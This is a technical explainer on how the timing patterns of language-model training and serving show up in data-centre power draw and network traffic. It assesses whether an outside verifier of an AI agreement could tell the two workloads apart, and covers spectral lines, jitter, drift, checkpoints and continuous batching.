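# Timing patterns of language model training and serving, and whether they can be told apart at the scale of a data centre

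## Training, serving and what can be measured from outside

A large language model is a program that produces text using a very large set of stored numbers, called its weights. The two main kinds of work data centres do with these models are training, which sets the weights, and serving (or inference), which applies the finished weights to users' requests. The same chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) built for AI, can do both. The basic reason the two are hard to tell apart on a single chip is that both come down to the same simple arithmetic (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

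The distinction between training and serving matters for proposed agreements that would limit large training runs but permit other computing. Suppose a site's operator declares that it only serves models. A verifier, perhaps an inspector from another signatory, wants to know whether the site is training a model but cannot read its software. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) treats this as a test between two hypotheses, that the site is running the declared serving load or that the operator has replaced that load with a training run.

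Interest in such checks is partly diplomatic. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could help the two countries cooperate on cross-border risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work suggests that states could keep logs of chip activity for later audit, re-run a sample of that activity on hardware both sides trust, or classify workloads from power draw, bandwidth and other things an outsider can detect. Classification from outside is attractive mainly because it need not involve code and weights that a government may regard as secret, as logs and re-runs do.

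### Why both jobs need many chips

Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions, combine these proposed changes (the gradients) across all chips, and update the weights. The step frequency is the number of steps per second, in hertz (Hz), so two-second steps have a frequency of 0.5 Hz.

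A large training run needs far more arithmetic than one chip could finish in a reasonable time. Developers therefore use data parallelism, in which each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each group computes gradients only for the text it has processed, so the groups pool their gradients before any of them updates its weights. Otherwise, the copies of the model would diverge. A communication operation of this kind, in which a group of chips exchange or combine data and wait for one another, is called a collective. Because of this waiting, thousands of chips compute and pause at the same time during training.

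Serving a request has two phases and, unlike training, involves no pooling of gradients. In the first phase, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel. In the second, decode, they generate the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each decode step is one pass of the model that produces the next token for every request in the current batch, and requests can join or leave the batch between passes. The speed of arithmetic limits prefill, while decode spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busier and draws more power.

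A large model may still need more memory than one chip has when it is served, so operators split it over several chips, which also run collectives among themselves. A replica is one complete copy of the served model, however many chips it occupies. Operators add replicas to serve more users, and the replicas can run independently. According to Scher and Thiergart, large-scale training links thousands of chips at high bandwidth, while efficient serving needs only groups of dozens to low hundreds. Serving has to pass only tokens between groups, which is far less data than the gradients that training must move.

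### Network traffic and power draw

Training and serving both leave traces in network traffic and power draw, and an outsider could in principle measure either at several levels. Traffic flows between chips inside a server, between servers, and between racks. A power sensor can sit on the supply cable of one chip, on the unit that feeds a server, on a rack, or on the input to the whole site.

Measurements taken close to the chip can be very detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded GPU current ten million times a second with a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the changing current in the wire it surrounds. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. A classifier distinguished training from all other workloads with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying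 Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a similar probe to one GPU and collected 23.4 hours of current data at about 200,000 samples a second.

A verifier with access to a whole data centre would probably have to accept much less detail. Kimpson and colleagues expect retrofitted meters to sit at the rack or the facility input and to sample about ten times a second. Measuring closer to the chips gives more detail but takes more work, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A few standard electricity meters may cover an entire site, while precise readings for each chip may require redesigned servers with a sensor between each of thousands of chips and its power supply. A site meter also includes the power used by other processors, network equipment and cooling, so anyone who wants the chips' share has to estimate the rest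 and subtract it.

The rhythm of training can still be seen in a whole data centre's power draw, at least when one job fills the site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes how the power swings of single chips add up to large swings for the data centre when most of a cluster's GPUs work on one training run. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that chips also fall idle together while they wait for the run to save a checkpoint, a stored copy of its progress. Scher and Thiergart quote a report by Meta's engineers, who saw power across the data centre fluctuate by tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1 405B.

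### How a repeating swing becomes a spectral line

*EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoother rack power supplies, gives an illustrative job on 50,000 GPUs in which the site draws 35 megawatts (MW) while its chips compute and 7 MW while they communicate. If the high phase lasts 0.7 seconds and the low phase 0.3, one training step takes a second. This split is realistic, since *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the compute-heavy share at 55% to 80% of each cycle. A chart of the site's power over five minutes would show 300 identical rectangular peaks.

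To find out what repeats, an analyst multiplies the record, moment by moment, by a smooth wave of some trial frequency and adds up the products. The pattern in this five-minute record repeats once a second, so each repeat lines up with the same part of a 1 Hz trial wave. Every second contributes the same amount, and the total grows for the full five minutes. A 1.1 Hz trial wave gains a tenth of a cycle on the pattern every second, so after ten seconds the contributions have cancelled. The analyst uses two trial waves a quarter-cycle apart at each frequency so that the result doesn't depend on when the record starts. A plot of the totals against trial frequency is the signal's frequency spectrum, and the narrow peak at 1 Hz is a spectral line. The line's width is roughly one divided by the length of the record, or about 0.003 Hz for five minutes, so a longer record gives a sharper line.

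Square-cornered battlements are not smooth waves, so weaker lines also appear at 2 Hz, 3 Hz and further multiples. If the power swings by an amount A and stays high for a fraction d of each step, the line at n times the step frequency stands for a wave of amplitude

(2A / πn) × |sin(πnd)|.

With A = 28 MW and d = 0.7, this comes to about 14.4 MW at 1 Hz, 8.5 MW at 2 Hz and 1.8 MW at 3 Hz.

Serving also repeats, but the batch changes between decode steps, and the step length changes with it. No single frequency matches the power draw for long, so the power should spread over a broad band of frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues assume this in their simulation, treating decode power as noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz. They chose the strength of the noise themselves because they had no measurements from a real facility. Real training isn't perfectly regular either. Its steps vary in length, which broadens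 its spectral line and makes the line's frequency drift.

The training step is one rhythm among several, and each belongs to a different timescale.

| Timescale | What happens | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds | One decode step | Serving |
| Around a tenth of a second, longer for long prompts | Prefill of one prompt | Serving |
| About 0.7 to 2 seconds in common models of the load; longer in some runs | One training step | Training |
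| Minutes | Bursts of requests; pauses for checkpoints | Serving; training |
| A day | Rise and fall of user demand | Serving |
| Weeks to months | A whole run, from start to finish | Training |

Sensors differ in which of these timing patterns they can resolve. A meter that takes ten readings a second is too slow to follow individual decode steps, but it takes several readings during each training step. A five-second recording from a chip shows decode in detail but is too short to show the daily cycle.

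### How two verification reports rate the signals

Scher and Thiergart go through the candidate signals one at a time, under a heading that describes the differences between training and serving as "speculative". They rate the feasibility of each signal and estimate how long it would take to design and put in place.

| Signal | Rating | Time needed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between servers | High | Under 1 year | New training methods may need less of it |
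| Traffic within a server | Medium | Under 1 year | Training and serving both depend on it |
| Chip utilisation | Medium | Under 1 year | An operator could disguise training for perhaps 20% more cost |
| Power draw | Medium | Under 1 year | It may not track utilisation closely |
| Numerical precision | Low | Under 1 year | Developers sometimes train at low precision too |
| Number of chips in a workload | Low | Under 1 year | One operator can split a big job into small ones |
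| Recorded signatures of permitted work | High | Under 2 years | Signatures may not stay stable |

A "High" rating means that the authors know of no major technological hurdle, and "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. Neither is an estimate of how often a test would give the right answer. The ratings also assume political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11, and the authors have low confidence in most of the ratings. The two Low ratings fit the scheme poorly, since both measures would take under a year to set up. They were evidently rated Low because they would not separate the workloads.

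The two traffic ratings differ because of how training and serving use chips. Inside a server, both jobs split a model across neighbouring chips and keep the links between them busy, so Scher and Thiergart doubt that heavy traffic there distinguishes the two. Training also pools gradients between servers, which serving mostly does not do. Scher and Thiergart would use that difference by capping bandwidth. Chips would sit in pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and outside links that can carry tokens but are too slow for gradients. Physical inspections and cameras could confirm the wiring. The cap would also hamper some permitted work, such as serving models that handle video, and better methods of training over slow links could make the cap useless.

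They are more cautious about power consumption. They think using it to classify chips is probably difficult against a well-resourced state, but more promising if inspectors get temporary access to the code. The inspectors would watch the operator run its usual permitted workloads and record the power use and traffic. After that they would need only the sensors, and would return to the code when readings differed from the record. An operator hiding training would then have to make it match a particular permitted workload, which is harder than making it not look like training.

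Baker and colleagues list six largely independent layers of verification, without grading them. Two rely on devices outside the chip: network taps, which copy data in transit, and analogue sensors such as power meters. The main job they assign to power meters is compute accounting, a check that declared work explains nearly all the computing a site has done. This is hard because a chip's utilisation can range from under 1% to around 90%, and no simple rule converts watts into operations. One of their three methods avoids that conversion by counting the hours in which chips are active and checking whether the pattern of power or traffic over time matches the declared workload. Timing tests belong with this method. They think its weak point is that an operator might fit the declared work into fewer chip-hours, keep its outward pattern, and use the remaining chip-hours for something else. They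 expect that operators will be able to circumvent the off-chip layers until much more research is done, and that these layers will suit agreements that can tolerate a modest amount of undeclared computing.

### The appeal of a meter off the chip

Chips already report their own power and utilisation, and these reports cost nothing extra to collect. But they pass through hardware and software that the operator controls, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator can forge them or replay old ones. New security features inside the chip could help, but a verifier would still have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, who may be in the country under inspection, and might have to wait for millions of existing chips to be replaced.

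A network tap avoids some of this, but Baker and colleagues explain that to capture all the traffic between chips, manufacturers would have to redesign or modify equipment that is often proprietary or packaged with the chip. To check what the chips exchange, the tap would also need unencrypted data or the key, although encryption alone does not hide when bursts of traffic occur.

A power meter is crude by comparison, but it can be simple enough for both sides to take apart, it can be fitted to an input cable of an existing building, and it does not interfere with the computing. The operator will still want proof that the device is not a tool for espionage, and the verifier will want proof that nobody has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest shared open designs and random inspections for both purposes. The operator also keeps control of everything behind the meter, including the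 job schedule and any batteries that smooth the power draw. A meter measures only the cable it is on, so inspectors would also have to look for hidden feeds and unmetered generators.

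## The repeating step of a training run

Within a training step, the chips compute, exchange data and wait for one another in an order that the developer sets before the run starts. Most large runs follow roughly the same order, though asynchronous and reinforcement-learning runs differ.

### One step from start to finish

A training run about the scale of Meta's for Llama 3.1 405B might use 16,384 GPUs to train a model with 405 billion parameters (another word for weights). If the developer spreads each copy of the model over 128 GPUs in 16 servers, the cluster holds 128 copies. With 16 million tokens in a batch, each copy processes 125,000 tokens per step. Its GPUs don't have enough memory to hold the intermediate results for all these tokens at once, so they process the tokens in smaller portions called micro-batches.

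In the forward pass, a micro-batch goes through the model's layers in order. With pipeline parallelism, the first server holds the first few layers and sends its results, called activations, to the second server, which holds the next few, and so on. The eight chips inside a server also split each large matrix multiplication (tensor parallelism) and exchange partial results many times per micro-batch. This tensor traffic is heavy, but Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMPrism* that it normally stays inside the server, where monitoring at the network switches cannot detect it.

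The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse to compute the gradients, so each server now sends results to the server before it. These pipeline messages are small and equal in size, and they travel while the chips keep computing. An observer at the switches would record light, steady traffic throughout both passes, and a power meter would record a high draw. The draw dips slightly at the start of the forward pass and the end of the backward pass, because the last servers have no work until the first micro-batch reaches them and finish before the first servers do. Engineers call this idle time a pipeline bubble.

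After the copies finish their micro-batches, the chips that hold the same slice of the model in each copy sum their gradients in a collective operation called an all-reduce, which sends a lot of data between servers in a short time. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) measured this traffic on a small scale, during training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with only 25 million parameters. Long stretches with almost no traffic alternated with groups of bursts, and the busiest five milliseconds carried data at about 60 times the average rate. The chips draw less power while they wait for the all-reduce to finish.

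Finally, each chip applies the combined gradients to its own slice of the weights. This update needs little arithmetic and is short compared with the two passes. The next step can then start immediately, because the software fetches new samples from storage while the GPUs are still computing (*A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, 2026).

In practice, computing and communicating overlap. The backward pass completes the gradients of the last layers first, so the chips can begin to exchange those while they work on the earlier layers. Power falls only during the part of the exchange that doesn't overlap with computing. A chip that computes and communicates at the same time also draws more power than one that only waits, which makes the dip shallower. A meter that averages over a longer time than the dip lasts makes it look shallower still.

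The Chinese developer DeepSeek used overlap extensively in training its V3 model. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, often on other servers, so it produces traffic throughout the step and not only at the end. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's pipeline schedule runs this communication alongside the computing and also shrinks the bubbles. Up to 20 of the processor blocks on each GPU worked on communication during training, so the chips were far from idle while doing it.

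Communication can still take up a large part of the step. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports traces from five production models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, in which communication took up to 20%, 27%, 53%, 43% and 55% of the step. Some of it may have run alongside computing, so these figures are upper limits on the length of the dip.

### How long a step takes

The length of a step depends on how much arithmetic a batch needs and how fast the chips do it:

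step time = 6 × parameters × tokens per batch / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it works out how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its weights. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into this arithmetic. Waiting for gradients and pipeline bubbles both lower it, so the formula gives the length of the whole step, including the time chips spend idle. For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count includes only those that each token passes through.

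For the example above, the batch needs 6 × 405 billion × 16 million operations, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁹. An H100 GPU has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second). At 40% utilisation, 16,384 of them perform about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the step takes 6 seconds, a frequency of 0.17 Hz. A run of 54 days, the length Jiang and colleagues give for the Llama model, would contain nearly 780,000 such steps.

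Other plausible settings give very different answers. All the rows below assume the same chip and the same utilisation.

| Parameters | Tokens per batch | Chips | Step time | Step frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4 million | 1,024 | 0.41 s | 2.4 Hz |
| 70 billion | 4 million | 2,048 | 2.1 s | 0.48 Hz |
| 405 billion | 16 million | 16,384 | 6.0 s | 0.17 Hz |
| 405 billion | 16 million | 65,536 | 1.5 s | 0.67 Hz |

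Published models of training power cover only part of this spread. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, by Ko and Zhu, assumes a frequency of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, or steps of 0.7 to 2 seconds. Ko and Zhu chose this range because grid-monitoring reports had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. Other work has since adopted the range. For instance, *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) calls it typical and cites an earlier study for it.

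Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, use training steps of 1 to 10 seconds, which repeat at 0.1 to 1 Hz. They cite production measurements on large H100 jobs, where power swung at intervals ranging from one second to a few tens of seconds. They study frequencies at which whole regions of a power grid can swing against each other, which probably influenced the range they chose.

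Meta's largest tests fall outside both ranges. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that normal steps took about 20 seconds on average, or 0.05 Hz. Extra chips can shorten steps, as in the last row of the table, but developers also use them to train bigger models on bigger batches. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, 98,000 chips running for 20 seconds do about twenty times as much arithmetic as the 6-second step in the example.

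A long step can also show up at higher frequencies, because a square-cornered power curve has spectral lines at multiples of the step frequency. Chaudhary and colleagues calculate that if the high-power phase fills 80% of the step, the line at twice the step frequency is 0.81 times as strong as the main one. The same formula gives about 0.54 for the line at three times the step frequency. The 6-second step would then produce lines at 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5 Hz, the last of them just inside Ko and Zhu's range. An oscillation near 1 Hz on the grid could therefore come from a job with steps much longer than one second.

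The developer can also choose the step time, within limits, by changing the batch size or by running more micro-batches before each gradient exchange. Chaudhary and colleagues recommend doing this to protect the grid. In their simulation, moving a job on 100,000 GPUs from 1.67 to 2.5 seconds per step cut the disturbance to the grid's frequency by a factor of 7.4. An operator could also change the step time to fall outside the range a verifier searches, though this might slow training. A test for training therefore has to cover a wide range of step times, not just those near one second (1 Hz).

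### Ko and Zhu's two-phase power model

Ko and Zhu wrote their model to study grid stability, and Kimpson and colleagues later took it over to simulate what a verifier's meter would record. Each step has a high-power phase for computing and a low-power phase for communication. Step number i lasts

1 / (f₀ × (1 + ξᵢ))

where f₀ is the run's step frequency and ξᵢ is a small random number, drawn afresh for each step. Power in the high phase stays near its nominal peak. In the low phase it drops by 30% on average, and both levels vary a little from step to step.

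| Quantity | Value for training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Step frequency f₀ | 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, one value per run | Grid-monitoring reports |
| Jitter (standard deviation of ξ) | 10% | Variation in GPU resource utilisation |
| High phase as a share of the step | 55% to 80%, a new value each step | GPU profiling studies |
| Average drop in the low phase | 30% of peak | A published study of training power |
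| Variation of each power level between steps | 5% of peak | The same study |
| Fast noise within the high phase | 2% to 5% of peak | Assumption that computing is noisier |
| Fast noise within the low phase | 1% to 3% of peak | The same assumption |

In their model, fine-tuning (further training of a finished language model on a smaller data set) follows the same pattern, but with a slower rhythm of 0.3 to 0.7 Hz and a much deeper drop of 80%.

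Ko and Zhu took these values from several sources because, they explain, measurements from the newest data centres were not yet public. The jitter figure looks like the weakest, since it comes from a study of variation in GPU utilisation, which can vary a good deal while the step length stays nearly the same. This matters because the sharpness of the spectral line depends mainly on jitter.

The depth of the drop is also uncertain. Chaudhary and colleagues assume that each GPU falls from its rated maximum of 700 watts to an idle 100, a far larger drop than Ko and Zhu's 30%. For 100,000 GPUs with a high-power phase that takes up 80% of each step, they get a spectral line with an amplitude of 24.9 MW. With a 30% drop, the same formula gives 8.7 MW. Chaudhary and colleagues present 24.9 MW as an upper limit because real chips draw more than idle power while they communicate, and because jitter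 and smoothing weaken the line. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026), which uses a similar two-level curve, also warns that a chip's rated power cannot replace a measured power trace.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) provides measurements to compare with these assumptions. One server with eight H100 GPUs drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a 13-billion-parameter language model and 1.86 kilowatts when idle. A complete stop would cut its power by about 77%, so a 30% drop implies that the chips stay fairly busy during the exchange. But the meter took only one reading a minute, which is much too slow to show the step itself.

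Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, logged GPU power at intervals of less than a second while training OLMo 2 7B, an open model. They describe the power as consistent during training, except when the run saved a checkpoint. This may be because most of the gradient exchange overlapped with computation, or because the steps were too short for the logger to separate.

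A rough estimate for the 405-billion-parameter example also suggests a short dip. Each chip holds about 3.2 billion parameters, so at two bytes each, its gradients take up 6.3 gigabytes. A common all-reduce method passes the data around a ring of chips twice, once to add it up and once to distribute the result, so each chip sends nearly 13 gigabytes. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives 40 gigabytes a second as a realistic speed for a fast network adapter. At that speed, even without any overlap, the exchange takes about 0.3 seconds, or 5% of the step, compared with 20% to 45% for Ko and Zhu's low phase.

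If the low phase shrinks from 20% of the step to 5% and the drop stays equally deep, the main spectral line loses almost three-quarters of its amplitude. The line at twice the frequency becomes nearly as strong as the main one, leaving a comb of weak lines. Real exchanges are often slower than this estimate, as the 20% to 55% in the production traces suggests, because networks get congested and some copies finish late. But a large and well-tuned run could produce a much weaker signal at the meter than the two-phase model implies.

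### Recovering the steps from network traffic

Overlap is less of a problem for an observer of the network, since gradient traffic has to flow whether or not the chips are computing. Jiang and colleagues used this in LLMPrism, a system built to help the staff of a cloud platform find out why some jobs were slow, when customers rent GPUs without disclosing how they train. LLMPrism works from flow records, which list the start time, duration and size of each transfer between two machines and the switches it crossed, so it doesn't need to read the data itself.

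The program first finds the jobs by putting any two GPUs that communicate into the same group, since GPUs exchange data only with others in the same job. At this stage a single job usually appears as several groups, because the switches do not record traffic between GPUs in the same server. The program then uses a map of the cluster to merge groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

Next the program sorts the traffic into pipeline messages and gradient exchanges. The gaps between transfers are much shorter within a step than between steps, so a statistical test for sudden changes can find the boundaries between steps. The program then counts the different transfer sizes each pair of GPUs uses within a step. If a pair usually sends transfers of a single size, it is passing pipeline messages, and if the sizes vary, it is exchanging gradients. Some gradient pairs look like pipeline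 pairs at first. The program corrects these by linking the gradient pairs it has found, because if A shares gradients with B and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same gradient group.

Every step ends with a burst of gradient traffic, so the end of each burst marks the end of a step. A program can use these markers to build a timeline for each GPU, treating the gaps between communications as computing time.

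LLMPrism found 19 jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs from one minute of records, and the platform's staff confirmed the jobs with the teams that ran them. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it labelled every communicating pair correctly, also from one minute of data, compared with 96% without the correction. Jiang and colleagues compared the timeline for another 1,024-GPU job with logs from the training software and found that the error stayed within 0.3%.

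These are very good results for a method that never looks inside the computers. But every job in the tests was a training job, so they did not test whether LLMPrism can tell training from serving. Its grouping rule would also group the chips of a large served model, since they exchange data too. The platform owner supplied the flow records and the map of the cluster and had good reason to make them accurate, whereas a verifier would have to get the same information from an operator who may be hiding something.

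### Jitter and drift

A run keeps largely the same settings for weeks, but how constant its step frequency stays depends on jitter, which is variation that is independent from one step to the next, and drift, which is a slow change in the average step length. The two affect the spectral line differently. Chaudhary and colleagues assume that the step frequency is constant for weeks, and Jiang and colleagues describe steps as consistent in length under normal conditions.

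Suppose jitter makes each step longer or shorter by a typical fraction σ. The errors partly cancel, but after n steps they still add up to about σ√n steps. With 10% jitter, a run is typically half a step ahead of or behind a perfect clock after 25 steps, and a trial wave at the average frequency then works against the pattern. With 1% jitter this takes 2,500 steps. The centre of the spectral line stays where it was, but the line broadens. Kimpson and colleagues give its width as about

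2π × σ² × f₀

For 10% jitter and a step frequency of 1 Hz, this width is 63 millihertz (mHz). That is about twenty times the resolution of a five-minute record, so the line's energy spreads out and its peak is lower. With 1% jitter the width is only 0.6 mHz, too narrow for a five-minute record to resolve. Higher lines widen more, because a given timing error is a larger part of a shorter cycle. The line at n times the step frequency is about n² times as wide, so with 10% jitter the third line of a 1 Hz run is over half a hertz wide and barely counts as a line.

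So it matters a great deal whether real jitter is nearer 10% or 1%, but there is little evidence. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) studied general deep-learning jobs and found that 65% of steps had a straggler, a worker that takes much longer than the others. Slow communication was the usual cause, and GPU computation caused none. Frontier language-model runs have faster networks and more engineers looking after them than these jobs did.

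Waiting for the slowest chip can make steps more regular. If the chips' times varied independently and followed a bell curve, the slowest of 16,384 would typically take about four standard deviations longer than average. That maximum would vary between steps by only about 0.3 of one chip's standard deviation, because some chip is always slow. In practice, occasional long delays make steps less regular. *PRISM* (2025), a method for predicting step times, concentrates on the slow end of the distribution because the last chip to finish sets the length of the step. Across 14 production runs, its estimates of the 95th-percentile step time were accurate to within 5.4%.

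*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of measured GPU power traces, includes a single score for regularity called spectral entropy. An analyst splits the power's fluctuation into K frequencies, finds the share p that belongs to each, and computes

−Σ p log p / log K

The score is 0 if all the fluctuation is at one frequency and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. The collection includes a trace of fine-tuning on four H100 GPUs, too few to show how a run on thousands behaves. But the same score would work on a trace from a larger site if an operator released one.

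Drift is better documented, since slow runs cost money. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines five months of records from a ByteDance training cluster. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of a 504-GPU training run, that study found that stragglers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU time. The same account also cites work by Wu and colleagues on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, where 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 GPUs slowed down and finished 35% late on average.

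The two studies disagree about the cause of slowdowns. Lin and colleagues mostly blame the workload, such as layers divided unevenly between pipeline stages and pauses while software frees unused memory. According to Jiang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues trace more than 81% of slowdowns in large jobs to network congestion. LLMPrism reports a similar network problem on its own platform. In one hour-long case, some switches carried gradient traffic at 30 to 60 gigabits a second, when 100 to 180 was normal.

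How long a slowdown lasts depends on its cause, according to published evidence gathered by Kimpson and colleagues. A slow part of the workload tends to persist for the whole job, so it lowers the step frequency without making it vary. Overheating GPUs, busy processors and congested links can cut the speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. The daily temperature cycle changes the speed by another 1% to 2%.

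Even the temperature effect is visible in principle, because it would move a 1 Hz line by 10 to 20 mHz over a day, several times the resolution of a five-minute record. A slowdown that made every step 35% longer would move the line from 1 Hz to 0.74 Hz, a shift of about four times the line's width at 10% jitter. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add drift to Ko and Zhu's model as a random wander that tends to return to the average, with a memory of about 50 steps, and they tried a range of sizes for it. A test for a peak at one fixed frequency loses a drifting line, so they developed a method that follows it.

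### Checkpoints, failures and changes of batch

The rhythm also stops from time to time, most regularly when the run saves a checkpoint. Morrison and colleagues recorded an average of over 600 watts per GPU while OLMo 2 7B was training and just over 100 watts while it was saving. They point out that one run can cause thousands of these drops unless its engineers take care. They have since made their own checkpoints faster, and a run that saves in the background might show little or no drop. A verifier could use deep drops at regular intervals as a second sign of training, one that repeats much less often than the step.

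Failures are less regular. On a recurring Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every two and a half hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, most often faulty GPU memory. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time training, so a meter at this scale would record long stretches of uninterrupted steps.

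Larger runs fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, whereas scaling up the smaller job's failure rate in proportion to the number of GPUs would give one about every 50 minutes. They call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, so the figure deserves some caution. In an ordinary synchronous run, every failure stops all the chips until the run has restarted from its last checkpoint, which takes up to ten minutes at this scale. Setting up the connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart can take several minutes.

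Such a run would train for 8 minutes out of every 18. With steps of 20 seconds, that is 24 steps in a row. If the failures came at even intervals, just one five-minute record in six would contain only normal training.

With Meta's method, when a chip fails, only the copy of the model that contains it drops out, and the other copies keep training. The repaired copy fetches the current weights from its neighbours and contributes zeros to one gradient exchange before it rejoins. In Meta's tests with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. The amount of text per step varies during a recovery, but the steps continue, and the power swing shrinks only by the missing copy's share. Runs that recover this way should be easier to detect than ones that stop completely.

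The steps after a restart don't stay in phase with the steps before it. Their frequency should return to roughly its old value, because the model, the batch and the number of chips are the same. It may not return exactly if a slow server has been replaced, since every step waits for the slowest server and replacing it can make all the steps shorter. *From Detection to Recovery* describes engineers repeatedly excluding servers that still worked but had become slow.

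Changing the batch size permanently shifts the frequency. By the step-time formula, doubling the tokens per batch on the same chips doubles the step time, so a run at 0.5 Hz would continue at 0.25 Hz. The power level can also change. When Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier with 4,096 images per batch instead of 512, the server's median draw rose from 4.68 to 6.26 kilowatts because the GPUs spent more of their time computing. If a line drops to half its frequency, a verifier may be seeing the same run with a larger batch.

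## The repeating step of a serving system

Serving repeats a decode step, much as training repeats a training step. But how long a decode step takes depends on which users' requests are in the batch, so it keeps changing.

### Continuous batching

With continuous batching, the server updates the batch after every decode step, removing finished requests and admitting waiting ones. A simpler server would finish every answer in a batch before accepting more requests, so places would be left empty once the shorter answers were done.

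Suppose a server has room for three requests. Requests A, B and C need five, two and four tokens. D and E, which need three and two, are waiting.

| Decode step | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | No change |
| 2 | A | B | C | B leaves, D joins |
| 3 | A | D | C | No change |
| 4 | A | D | C | C leaves, E joins |
| 5 | A | D | E | A and D leave |
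| 6 | empty | empty | E | E leaves |

The server finishes all five requests in six steps. The simple server would need eight, because D and E could not start until A had finished.

Before D's first decode step, the chips must run prefill on its prompt. Prefill stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token of the prompt so that later steps don't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, grows by one entry with each new token. The requests in a batch therefore differ in how much cached context they have. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) notes that larger batches and longer sequences both lengthen the step.

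### Lockstep within a replica

When tensor parallelism splits a served model over several chips, the chips must add up their partial results in an all-reduce before any of them can continue. *RPEG* (2026), a paper on a method for training reasoning models, counts two all-reduces per layer in each forward pass, one after the attention block, which relates a token to earlier ones, and one after the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so its decode step contains 160 all-reduces. If a step takes 9 milliseconds (ms), the chips wait for one another about every 56 microseconds, so none can get far ahead of the others.

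Each exchange is small because each request contributes the results for only one token. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) reports 128 kilobytes per exchange for a 70-billion-parameter model with eight requests in the batch. The number of exchanges grows with the length of the answer. In the tests for *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025), a 128-token answer needed 127 times as many communication operations in decode as in prefill, because prefill produces the first token in a single pass and decode needs one pass for each of the other 127.

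Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. Each layer with experts then needs two collectives. A dispatch sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts, and a combine returns the results. If a token uses k experts spread evenly over n chips, the expected number of chips it reaches is

n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ)

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) estimates that, with 16 chips and 8 experts per token, a token's experts are spread across about 6.5 chips on average. Even a single token therefore requires a good part of the group to exchange data at every mixture-of-experts layer.

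*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes an implementation in which each chip, after sending all its tokens, sends a flag to every other chip. It then checks repeatedly for the other chips' flags, and the dispatch ends only when it has received all of them. The chips in Huawei's cloud service wait for one another in a similar way, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), which reports tests with the experts split 128 ways.

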